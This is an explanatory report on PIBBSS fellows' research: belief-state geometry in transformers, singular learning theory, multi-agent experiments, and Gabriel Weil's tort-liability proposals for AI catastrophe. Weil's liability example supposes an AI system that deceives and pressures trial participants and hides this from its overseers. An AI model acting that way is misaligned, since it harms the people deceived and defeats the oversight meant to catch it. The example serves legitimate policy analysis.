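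Joseph Bloom, who had mentored Matthew Clarke that summer, also disputed Kidd's concern, and Ammann described her preferred share as similar to the one he suggested. Bloom worked on interpretability himself and expected many people to consider him mainstream. Clarke's project is a good argument for Bloom's side, because a cancer biologist can bring different habits of analysis to a mainstream question. If PIBBSS had excluded interpretability, it would have lost one of its better examples of using knowledge from one field in another.

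Ammann's percentages are ambiguous because "empirical ML profiles/projects" could refer to fellows with a machine-learning background or to projects on machine learning. At least three of the twelve projects in 2024 involved experiments on language models, or 25 percent, which is already above her warning level. But one of those three fellows, Clarke, had a background in biology. Counting people's backgrounds makes more sense if PIBBSS aims to bring in outside knowledge, while counting projects makes more sense if it aims to protect unusual questions.

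Lucas Teixeira gave the fullest defense of working with current models. In his view, PIBBSS had always studied proxies for superintelligent AI, such as brains and ant colonies, and current AI systems are arguably closer proxies. He warned that researchers make mistakes when they forget that these systems are only proxies. He opposed the idea that people must do a great deal of philosophy before starting experiments, and he preferred quick feedback from deep-learning systems to working from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

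This answers the complaint that PIBBSS had abandoned its original idea, but only partly answers Kidd. Future systems may differ greatly from today's, and his insurance would be most valuable if they do. A program that studied language models instead of ants, brains and markets would rely on one close proxy rather than several distant ones. If that proxy were misleading, all the projects could go wrong together.

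Teixeira seems to have recognized the danger. He did not want his own taste to limit the fellowship, and he thought the case for hosting slower theoretical work was stronger now that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a center of agent-foundations research, had recently changed direction. He developed a middle position in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, which argues for "use-inspired basic research", meaning basic science with a clear practical purpose. The purpose named in the title is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

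Part of the disagreement came from discussing two PIBBSS programs at once, one for affiliates and one for fellows. Kidd first made his comments on PIBBSS's funding request for the affiliates. Teixeira acknowledged that his preference for quick experiments was strongest in the first group of affiliates and in the wording of that request. But Ammann's percentages were for the fellowship. Only one of the twelve fellowship projects in 2024, Clarke's, was clearly mainstream interpretability, so Kidd's fear was better founded for the affiliates than for the fellows.

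### The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

The clearest change PIBBSS announced for 2025 was a track in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. PIBBSS planned to admit up to six fellows to this track, with funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation. These fellows would do everything with the general cohort. The announcement came before selection and set no quotas for other research areas, so it doesn't show the cohort's final makeup.

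The track was a sensible answer to both problems in this section. Its suggested fields included game theory, behavioral economics, political science, organizational psychology and the anthropology of cooperation. Researchers in these fields study how individuals with different interests behave together, and they can study AI agents in the same way without translating their theory into gradients and weights. The topics also included AI systems' abilities and tendencies that affect cooperation, which researchers can test on existing models. PIBBSS offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant to the fellowship, which may have helped it reach people outside its usual networks.

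The calls for both 2026 cohorts list eligible disciplines but don't divide the places by research area. PIBBSS's call for Cape Town was broad, which at least suggests that the organization had not narrowed the fellowship to interpretability. The organization's longer appointments were more specialized. PrincInt's topics at the Fields Institute, for example, included how to trace a model's behavior back to its training data. Interpretability work like this is partly the direction Kidd feared, though the mathematics is hardly mainstream, and PrincInt kept this work separate from the fellowship.

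Neither 2026 call mentions coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) as a reason to expect less machine-learning experience. These tools should help with the technical support that fellows in 2024 wanted for their experiments. In 2022, however, the organizers thought fellows lacked concepts. An evolutionary biologist can now have an agent write her training code and explain gradient descent, but she still has to think to ask whether a weight with no effect on performance drifts as a neutral mutation does.

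## What natural scientists and mathematicians produced

The natural-science project that is easiest to follow in print came from a physicist and a neuroscientist who both thought at first that it would not work. Paul Riechers had earned his doctorate in theoretical physics in the group of James Crutchfield, who led the development of computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer has to keep track of to predict a process as well as its past allows. Adam Shai had a doctorate from Caltech and had most recently worked at Stanford, according to MATS. He trained rats on simple tasks to study how expectations affect the way the brain processes what the animal sees. He had come across computational mechanics about eight years earlier but had never found a way to apply it to brains.

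In AXRP's *36* (2024), an episode of an AI safety podcast, both men describe how Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel got them thinking about neural networks. Both objected that computational mechanics deals with systems that change over time, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Riechers changed his mind when he began thinking about how the network's internal state changes from one word of a text to the next.

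Shai began the work on a separate grant and continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate, and Riechers was a MATS fellow for part of the time, according to their first write-up, the forum post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Neither did the work as an ordinary fellow with a mentor's project. The people who told Riechers about MATS wondered whether it was too junior for him, but he valued being surrounded by people who understood machine learning, his weak point. Shai also helped him with the details of transformers, while Riechers knew the mathematics, which Shai says he still doesn't fully grasp.

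### What a good predictor has to remember

Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. A reader who knows this rule but starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the source is. At first, each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3. Then the reader sees a 1. The source always emits a 1 at the fixed-1 position but only half the time at the random position, so this 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed one as a random one. The reader should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

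These probabilities make up the reader's belief state. The rule for updating it after each symbol is:

new belief = (old belief × T) ÷ (sum of the entries in old belief × T)

T is a table for the symbol that has just appeared. For each pair of hidden positions, it gives the probability that a source in the first position emits that symbol and moves to the second. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

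| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After both 10 and 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw 01, and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 if the reader saw 10. A reader who remembered only the odds for the next symbol would confuse the two cases and predict badly one step later.

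A theorem in computational mechanics implies that a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from each symbol to the next, must distinguish such belief states to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols, so the same requirement was only a hypothesis for transformers.

### The fractal and its controls

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis on a source with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. The source stays in its current state 90 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time it emits the letter its state favors. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Plotting the correct belief after every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats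 at smaller and smaller scales.

They trained a small transformer on the letters alone. Then they recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Using linear regression, they found a flat slice through this 64-dimensional space in which each input's position matched the correct belief, and the fractal was clearly visible in it.

Regression on 64 numbers can produce a convincing picture by accident, so the picture needs controls to support it. The pattern was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually. When the researchers fitted the regression to 20 percent of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, every point collapsed to the center of the triangle.

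The fractal is not conclusive evidence, however, because for this source the odds for the next letter already determine the belief. A network that stored only those odds would show the same picture. A second source avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give identical odds for the next bit. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and differences in the next-bit odds much less closely (R² = 0.31).

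For the second source, the researchers could recover the whole pattern only by combining all the layers. This makes sense, because the last layer needs only the odds for the next bit. At a hackathon that PIBBSS helped to run, one participant found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Another built a transformer by hand that solved the second task perfectly without laying out the beliefs in this simple linear way, so training tends to produce this layout, but the task doesn't require it.

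Shai and Riechers had studied sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. They had shown that the network contained the beliefs, but not how it updated them.

### How attention approximates the update

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a MATS project, explains much of the missing mechanism. It starts from a conflict between the theory and how transformers are built. The correct rule for updating beliefs works through the symbols one at a time, because each update needs the previous belief. But attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, handles all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their separate contributions.

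They therefore worked out the best belief that a sum of this kind can produce. The sum starts with the belief before any symbols appear and adds a correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one the reader had seen. For the source that emits 0, 1 and a random bit, the result is wrong after 11. The second 1 by itself gives 2/3 to "random bit next" and 1/3 to "0 next". The first 1 by itself, moved forward one step, gives 2/3 to "0 next" and 1/3 to "1 next". Adding both corrections to the starting belief of 1/3 each gives 2/3 to "0 next" and 1/3 to "random bit next". In fact a 0 is certain, because the second of two 1s in a row can only be the random bit. The sum doesn't capture this because it treats each 1 separately.

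In transformers trained on the three-letter source, the internal states just after attention formed a fractal that differed from the final one and matched the one predicted by this restricted rule. The equations also predicted how much weight attention gives to each earlier letter. For one of the sources, they predicted that each step further back would multiply the weight by 0.55, so a letter five steps further back would count for about 5 percent as much. The trained network's attention closely followed this curve. The next part of the layer then turned the restricted fractal into the final one. Simplex, the organization Shai and Riechers founded, says the match is good but not perfect.

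This result is stronger than a pattern found by regression, because the researchers derived the network's inner workings from the data before examining it. But they did this for one family of very simple sources, and the derivation relies on that family's convenient mathematics.

Simplex also used belief updating to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Text comes from many sources, so a model has to infer which source produced its prompt as well as what comes next. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on flips from 29 coins, whose chances of heads were evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. If the coin in the prompt is fair and the first flip is heads, the network should infer that the coin is probably biased toward heads and give the next flip about a 66 percent chance of heads. Its average error is then 1.07 bits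 on the second flip, up from 1 bit on the first. The network's predictions for a fair coin should therefore get worse at first as it reads more flips, and Simplex's experiments confirmed this.

### Too many hidden states

Natural language has far more hidden states than any network has dimensions, so a language model can't store the full triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) investigated one way around this. If the world consists of separate parts, a network could store a small belief about each part instead of one large belief about every combination.

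A complete belief about N parts with three states each takes 3^N − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part take 2N in total. For 20 parts, that is about 3.5 billion dimensions compared with 40.

The researchers ran five hidden sources at once and combined their outputs into a single symbol, one of 432. Nothing in the training data indicated that there were five sources. Representing a separate belief about each source would take ten dimensions in total. Representing a single belief about all five together would take 242, or 135 to capture 95 percent of the variation. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity, even though the network had 120 available.

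Keeping separate beliefs about each source loses no information when the sources are independent, so the researchers also tested a case where it does. They replaced a share of the symbols with random ones, which creates links that separate beliefs can't represent. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They spread into extra dimensions and improved their predictions only later, and more so when there was more noise.

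This partly answers the problem of size, because it gives a reason to expect that even a large model contains small patterns that researchers could study one at a time. It does not show whether the structure of natural language divides as neatly, since the researchers built the five sources to be separable.

### Looking inside real language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on existing models. Andrew Jun Lee, of the University of California, Los Angeles, did his work on the paper in MATS, and Shai and Riechers were co-authors. The researchers gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources. They had designed 30 of these sources for the study, so those were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. For each source, they checked whether a regression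 could recover the correct belief from the model's internal activity.

The regression could recover the beliefs from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and source. The researchers then changed the activity at the last ten letters to match a different belief. The models' predictions moved toward what the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This makes it much harder to argue that the regression had found a by-product that doesn't affect the predictions.

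Some doubts remain. The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, and were then typically only about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that looks at the last three to five letters. The internal activity contained better information than the output reflected. A belief also includes the odds for the next letter, so those odds alone may have caused part of the effect of the changes. The researchers could not establish whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead. The prompts were also strings of the letters F, Q and V, which are very unlike ordinary text.

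In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Matthew Levinson, an independent researcher with a scholarship from Simplex, looked for belief states in ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct answer. Levinson searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might form a triangle or a similar shape, and selected 13 candidates. If a group encodes a real mixture of possibilities, its position in the shape should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

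With only three random groups for comparison, all five successes would have fallen among the 13 real groups about 30 percent of the time even if real and random groups had been equally likely to pass. Levinson's second piece of evidence is that so few random groups resembled a triangle closely enough to be tested. But when he changed the model's activity to steer what it wrote, the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones.

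One group did well on both counts. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person, so the model might represent who is speaking or being spoken about. Even for this group, a second model could not reliably recognize the second-person corner from the text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right.

### What the theory could do for safety

None of these experiments detects or prevents harmful behavior by an AI system. Shai's most practical argument is that researchers can't reliably test the tools they use to look inside networks unless they know the right answer, as they do with an artificial source. Levinson ran such a test before trying his method on Gemma, applying it to a small network trained on five combined sources. The method found all five without his specifying what to look for, but its average R² was only 0.61. It probably recovers less in real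 cases than in this designed one.

Riechers hopes that a better understanding of AI will also help people decide what to do about it, even if what they learn is bad. One reader of Simplex's 2025 progress report asked how Simplex weighed the risk that such basic research might make AI more capable as easily as it makes AI safer. This objection applies to much of interpretability research and is hard to answer while the applications are still distant.

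The theory was also originally about an observer that only watches. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked how it would apply to an AI system that acts and changes what it observes, and in 2024 Riechers could point only to preliminary work. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two sources that influence each other and recovered the transformer's beliefs about each source separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. The sources are still simple mathematical processes, but people who worry about groups of AI agents will eventually need to study this kind of mutual influence.

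Simplex has grown into a research organization with its own team. Astera, its main backer, describes it in *AI safety* as the largest of Astera's efforts to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Shai and Riechers now mentor a MATS stream together, so physicists can join a research agenda already framed in terms of physics.

### Features that switch on together

The features in Matthew Clarke's project came from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Levinson later used. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given word. Each number is a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognizable thing, such as a place name or a line of computer code. The method is most useful if the features are independent, because researchers can then study them one at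 a time.

If two features are independent and each is active on 1 percent of words, they should coincide on 0.01 percent, or 100 words in a million. If they coincide on 5,000, something links them. According to PIBBSS, Clarke counted such coincidences and found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most pairs coincide rarely but a few do so far more often than a bell curve would allow.

Biologists ask a similar question when they look for genes that are active in the same cells, and they know the answer can easily mislead. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other, because a third controls both, or because the sample mixed two kinds of tissue. Likewise, two features may be active together because the language model uses them jointly, because the autoencoder split one idea into two, or because the text mentions two things together, such as days and months. Counting how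 often features are active together identifies the groups that need explaining, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The work on belief states may help here. Levinson's test addresses a closely related problem, although he grouped features by the directions they represent rather than by how often they occur together. Several features can cover neighboring parts of one range and look like a mixture without being one. If the whole group predicts the next word no better than its best single feature, the features are more likely to be covering one range than forming a mixture. A natural next step would be to apply this test to groups like Clarke's.

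One mentor in the 2024 survey described a project as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks). The project was probably Clarke's, since no other that year fits the description as well. This is modest praise for an established researcher in the field, but good for someone who had been modeling tumors until that June.

### Singular learning theory and where training gets stuck

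Two other projects looked at training. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings give the same predictions. For example, the model y = a × b × x makes the same predictions with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6, so no amount of data can determine both numbers. Ordinary statistical formulas assume that this doesn't happen.

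The theory's central quantity is the free energy of a region of possible settings:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average error of the best settings in the region. λ measures the region's effective complexity, and m is a correction for its shape. A learner that follows the rules of probability exactly gives the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy, so a simpler region can receive more probability than one with lower error.

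In an ordinary model with two adjustable numbers, λ and m are both 1. In the y = a × b × x model, λ is 1/2 and m is 2 when the true product is zero. With 1,000 examples, the complexity terms total 6.9 for the ordinary model and 1.5 for the other. The second model behaves as if it were much simpler, even though it has as many adjustable numbers. This effect is one proposed explanation of why enormous networks don't just memorize their training data.

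The formula also predicts sudden changes during learning. Suppose a complicated region has an average error 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 2. If the other terms are equal, the formula favors the simple region up to about 1,460 examples and the complicated one after that. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms during training, hope to use such transitions to recognize new abilities in a network. Timaeus, one of the two institutions where Gietelink Oldenziel worked when the belief-state paper appeared, specializes in this approach.

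But developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which works on small random batches of examples and doesn't follow the rules of probability exactly. In 2023, Guillaume Corlouer tested whether the theory still holds for this method. He simulated many training runs on models with one or two adjustable numbers, which are small enough to compare with the theory directly.

The simulations agreed with the theory when training moved from an ordinary region to a singular one, where many settings are equivalent or nearly so, but seemed to disagree with it when training got stuck. According to the abstract that Nora and Dusan quote, some singular regions affected how fast training converged and made training much less likely to escape to another region.

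A still smaller model, y = w² × x with a correct answer of w = 0, suggests why this can happen. At w = 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and inputs of typical size 1, an average step moves w by 0.0002. In the ordinary model y = w × x, the same step would be 0.01, or 50 times larger. At exactly w = 0, the slope is zero for every example, so the random choice of examples can't move w away from 0. An exact probabilistic learner can reach any region that the evidence favors, but gradient descent has to get there in steps, which in this model shrink toward zero as w approaches 0.

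This matters for predicting transitions, because the formula might correctly give the point at which a complicated region becomes the better choice while the network stays where it is. Corlouer's models were tiny, and a large network has many more directions in which to escape. Still, a disagreement in the simplest possible case is useful, because anyone applying the theory to large networks has to explain why it doesn't matter there. Wesley Erickson's 2024 project addressed the same question by investigating whether the noise in gradient descent includes occasional very large jumps and how they would affect learning.

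Yevgeny Liokumovich, the assistant professor from Toronto in the 2024 cohort, worked on the constant, the last term of the formula. Theorists often leave it out because the other terms eventually outgrow it. But with 1,000 examples, the complexity terms in the example above come to only 1.5, so a constant of 2 or 3 could reverse a comparison between two regions. PIBBSS reports that he derived the constant and other finer terms.

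Liokumovich also extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. This prior is a standard way to choose starting probabilities when there is no reason to favor particular settings, and it gives more weight to settings where a small change greatly affects the predictions. In the y = a × b × x model, a and b can always be changed together in a way that leaves the predictions the same, so the usual formula gives every setting a weight of zero, which makes it useless. A mathematician can fix this without knowing much about language models, and PIBBSS thought Liokumovich might not have moved into such work without the fellowship.

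### Army ants and groups of language models

Matthew Lutz ran experiments to look for collective abilities in groups of language models similar to those of army ants, which link their bodies to make living bridges without any ant needing a plan of the bridge. He was particularly interested in the kinds of failure that might come with such abilities.

Nora and Dusan describe the question and the experiments but give no result. It is difficult to compare a group fairly with a single, more powerful model. Ant biologists don't have this problem, because there is no single, more powerful ant to compare with a colony. Suppose ten copies of a small model working together solve 60 percent of a set of problems, and a larger model solves 50 percent. The group's higher score could come from having ten attempts rather than from working together. If the larger model solves 65 percent when it also gets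 ten attempts, the group's score is evidence only that more computing helps.

The analogy is also weaker than it first appears, because ants can build a bridge without understanding bridges, whereas every copy of a language model has learned from many descriptions of people planning and working together. If a group of models did something unexpected, researchers would need to check whether it emerged from simple interactions, as in ants, or whether one copy proposed a plan and the others followed it. The second would probably be easier to monitor, since the plan would appear in the models' messages.

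Sambita Modak, another 2023 fellow, applied evolutionary theory to similar systems. In her first experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote text, and she tracked how its traits changed, much as a biologist tracks a lineage. She then gave groups of models a space to occupy and resources to consume, and reviewed the similarities and differences between evolution in biology and in language models. In 2024, Nadine Spychala began exploring whether mathematical measures of emergence could help evaluate the safety of AI systems. Answering Lutz's question requires a measure like this, because it could separate what a group does from what its members would do anyway. PIBBSS calls her investigation preliminary.

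### Neuroscience methods that did not carry over

The 2023 fellow who had trouble applying neuroscience methods to language models did not name the methods in the survey, but they may have been among the many that compensate for incomplete and noisy recordings. Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of an animal's brain cells, and the same stimulus produces a slightly different response each time. A researcher studying a language model can read every number in it, repeat an input exactly and change one part to see what happens, so she doesn't need these methods.

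The same fellow thought one approach was worth keeping, the study of the geometric patterns that large populations of neurons form together. The belief-state results support this judgment, since examining one unit at a time would not have revealed the fractal. Jan Bauer took a related approach in 2024, using computational neuroscience to study the geometry of in-context learning.

Shai's experience also suggests that a neuroscientist's methods may be more useful than their theories. He had believed that intelligence depended on details such as feedback loops between cells and the complicated branches of individual neurons. ChatGPT convinced him that he was wrong, because its behavior shocked him even though transformers are much simpler. He kept a neuroscientist's way of designing experiments. To study an ability such as abstraction, a neuroscientist looks for the simplest task that requires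 it, trains a rat on that task and examines the rat's brain while the rat performs it.

He described on AXRP how he would do this with a transformer. Two sources would follow the same hidden rule, but one would produce As and Bs and the other Xs and Ys. A network could learn each source perfectly without detecting that they share a rule. To test whether it had found the shared rule, researchers would give it sequences mixing all four letters, though it had never seen such sequences in training, and check whether it could still predict what came next. They would also examine how the network represents its beliefs about each source. The two sets of beliefs should line up in the same part of its internal space if it had found the shared rule, and might lie in different parts if it had learned the sources separately.

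## What economists, lawyers, philosophers and other social researchers produced

Gabriel Weil, the only lawyer among the 2023 PIBBSS fellows, taught tort law at Touro University in New York and mostly researched climate policy. He had known about the debate over AI risk for more than ten years. He explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that he had thought of it as a technical problem and could not see a role for himself. His mentor, Alan Chan of the AI institute Mila, helped him with the technical side, and Weil contributed a way of thinking he already used in environmental law.

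When a company's activity harms people who are neither its owners nor its customers, economists call the harm an externality, and the standard remedy is to make the company pay for it. For climate change, many economists favor a tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever it comes from, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks a tax on AI would be hard to set, because nobody can yet measure how much danger a new system adds, but that a victim can often trace an accident to one system and its developer. He therefore chose lawsuits as the way to make companies pay.

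*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) applies this to American tort law, under which people sue over accidents and most other wrongs that are not breaches of contract. The article is about 80 pages long and took Weil about six months, twice the length of the fellowship. He told AXRP that he could in principle have written it without mentioning AI, because many of the weaknesses it describes affect tort law in general. His work produced a policy rather than the models of intelligent behavior that PIBBSS's founders had mainly hoped to find in other fields.

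### Why ordinary lawsuits fall short

In most accident cases, the victim has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, points out how narrow this question is. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer for everyone else.

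An AI company could follow every established safety practice and still release a dangerous system, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable. A victim who sued would probably lose. Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm however careful it had been. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay for general readers, gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger.

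Weil told Rhode Island legislators that product liability would add little. It may not cover AI that a company gives away or provides as a service. To prove a design defect, a victim also has to show that the company could have made the product safer without giving up too much in price or performance, which is much like proving negligence.

Strict liability still would not deter a company from risking a disaster larger than it could pay for, or human extinction, after which nobody could sue. Weil believes insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, although his article assumes a limit of $1 trillion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion would pay for about 1,000 deaths. A company that risks killing a million people therefore faces much the same penalty as one that risks killing several thousand, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

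Weil proposes charging for such risks when a smaller accident happens. Courts award compensatory damages to make up for a victim's loss and sometimes add punitive damages, partly to discourage the conduct. Under his proposal, a jury would add punitive damages if the accident suggested that the same system could easily have caused a catastrophe.

### What a near miss would cost

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its overseers. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each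 of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil's forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind the company could pay for. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all injuries.

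Suppose two people suffer equal losses, one because an AI system deceived them and the other because of an ordinary software fault. Precautions that halved such deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, which gives a value of 1. Halving such software faults would cut the risk by only 10 percent, which gives a value of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the first person gets five-sixths of the punitive damages and the second gets one-sixth. This rewards companies for fixing the faults whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe.

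The meaning of CT is less clear. A system might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so that N is $1 million, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that would cost one victim $10 million. If CT is the harm that the company should have expected beforehand, it is $100,000, and the victim of the smaller accident gets $100 million in punitive damages under the formula. But Weil also writes that estimating CT only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. In that case, CT is $10 million and the punitive damages are only $1 million.

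| Meaning of CT | Punitive damages after the accident | Average cost to the company, at 1 chance in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm expected beforehand | $100 million | $1 million |
| Harm actually done | $1 million | $10,000 |

Only the first meaning achieves Weil's aim of making companies expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. His clinical trial example follows the second, since it divides the $2 billion among the participants without accounting for how likely such an accident was. If the chance had been 1 in 100, the first meaning would require $200 billion in punitive damages, 20 times what Weil thinks insurers will now cover. With a $10 billion limit, damages could cover a $2 billion risk in full only if the chance of a near miss was at least 20 percent.

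### Objections to the proposal

A reader of Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, raised a related worry that the threat of lawsuits would discourage only small incidents. Weil agreed that his system would not work well if companies expected few "warning shots", meaning accidents small enough to pay for but that reveal a larger danger. He also acknowledged that companies might learn to prevent warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe, which was why he wanted the formula to give so much weight to the link between the two.

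His other safeguard is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous systems. A company that thought an accident unlikely would still have to persuade an insurer to cover its system before releasing it. But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster costs ten or a thousand times that amount.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem when they decide how strict a rule should be, and earlier, before a system has failed in a revealing way. His argument doesn't require juries' estimates to be accurate, as long as they are not consistently too high or too low. This is a good answer to people who would prefer regulation, but experts' estimates of AI risk differ by such large factors that it is hard to see how anyone would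 notice a consistent error.

Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts hesitate to set them at many times the compensatory damages because the Constitution guarantees due process. In Weil's clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages. He thinks courts could adopt strict liability for AI on their own, but that his version of punitive damages would probably need legislation.

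*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also makes the due process objection, and adds that these damages would send developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they might not take more care. It proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies can't, and charge developers according to the danger. Developers would pay in advance, so the scheme wouldn't depend on rare warning shots. But the government would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as Weil's juries, without an accident to learn from.

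Weil had already rejected the American nuclear liability system as a model for AI. That system caps what operators owe and leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He left open whether it suits nuclear power, but argued that regulators know what rules make reactors safe, whereas nobody can yet write such rules for AI. This criticism would apply less to a government insurer whose premiums accurately reflected the risk, since developers would still pay for it.

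Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want to rely mainly on regulation, with lawsuits filling the gaps. They worried that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil answered that strict liability would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can reward useful research directly. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can make insurance against injury so much more expensive that it hurts the people it should protect.

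Weil acknowledges several limits. A company could escape judgments by moving abroad, and governments that took over AI development would be hard to sue. Some harms have no clear defendant. No court would blame a company for publishing a model that rivals learn from, even if a third company then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead.

### What reached the legislatures

In February 2025 Weil testified for a Rhode Island bill that would make AI developers liable for harm their systems caused to non-users. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes Weil and no other outside expert. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), in March a Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study, which usually means it will not advance.

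In February 2026, Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It would make a developer liable, however careful it was, if its AI system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it, unless the user or a company that modified the system was at fault. This is closer to an employer's responsibility for its staff than to the rule for dynamite, because a developer can escape liability by showing that the system met the standard expected of humans in the same job.

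In Weil's clinical trial example, the developer would owe the $10 million under the bill, because a human recruiter who deceived patients would have committed a tort. The developer would owe nothing for the catastrophe it had risked, because the bill does not provide for punitive damages. Those damages make up 99.5 percent of the $2.01 billion that Weil would charge. The bill also does not require insurance.

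The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) is the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025) describes a similar proposal from June 2025 that applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It covers injuries to people other than users, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and was in committee in January 2026.

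In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* offered legislators a model bill that uses the same comparison with blasting. It applies strict liability only after an AI system has killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Weil's clinical trial would fall far below this threshold. The bill is strictest about disasters that might bankrupt the developer, where Weil thinks the threat of a lawsuit is weakest.

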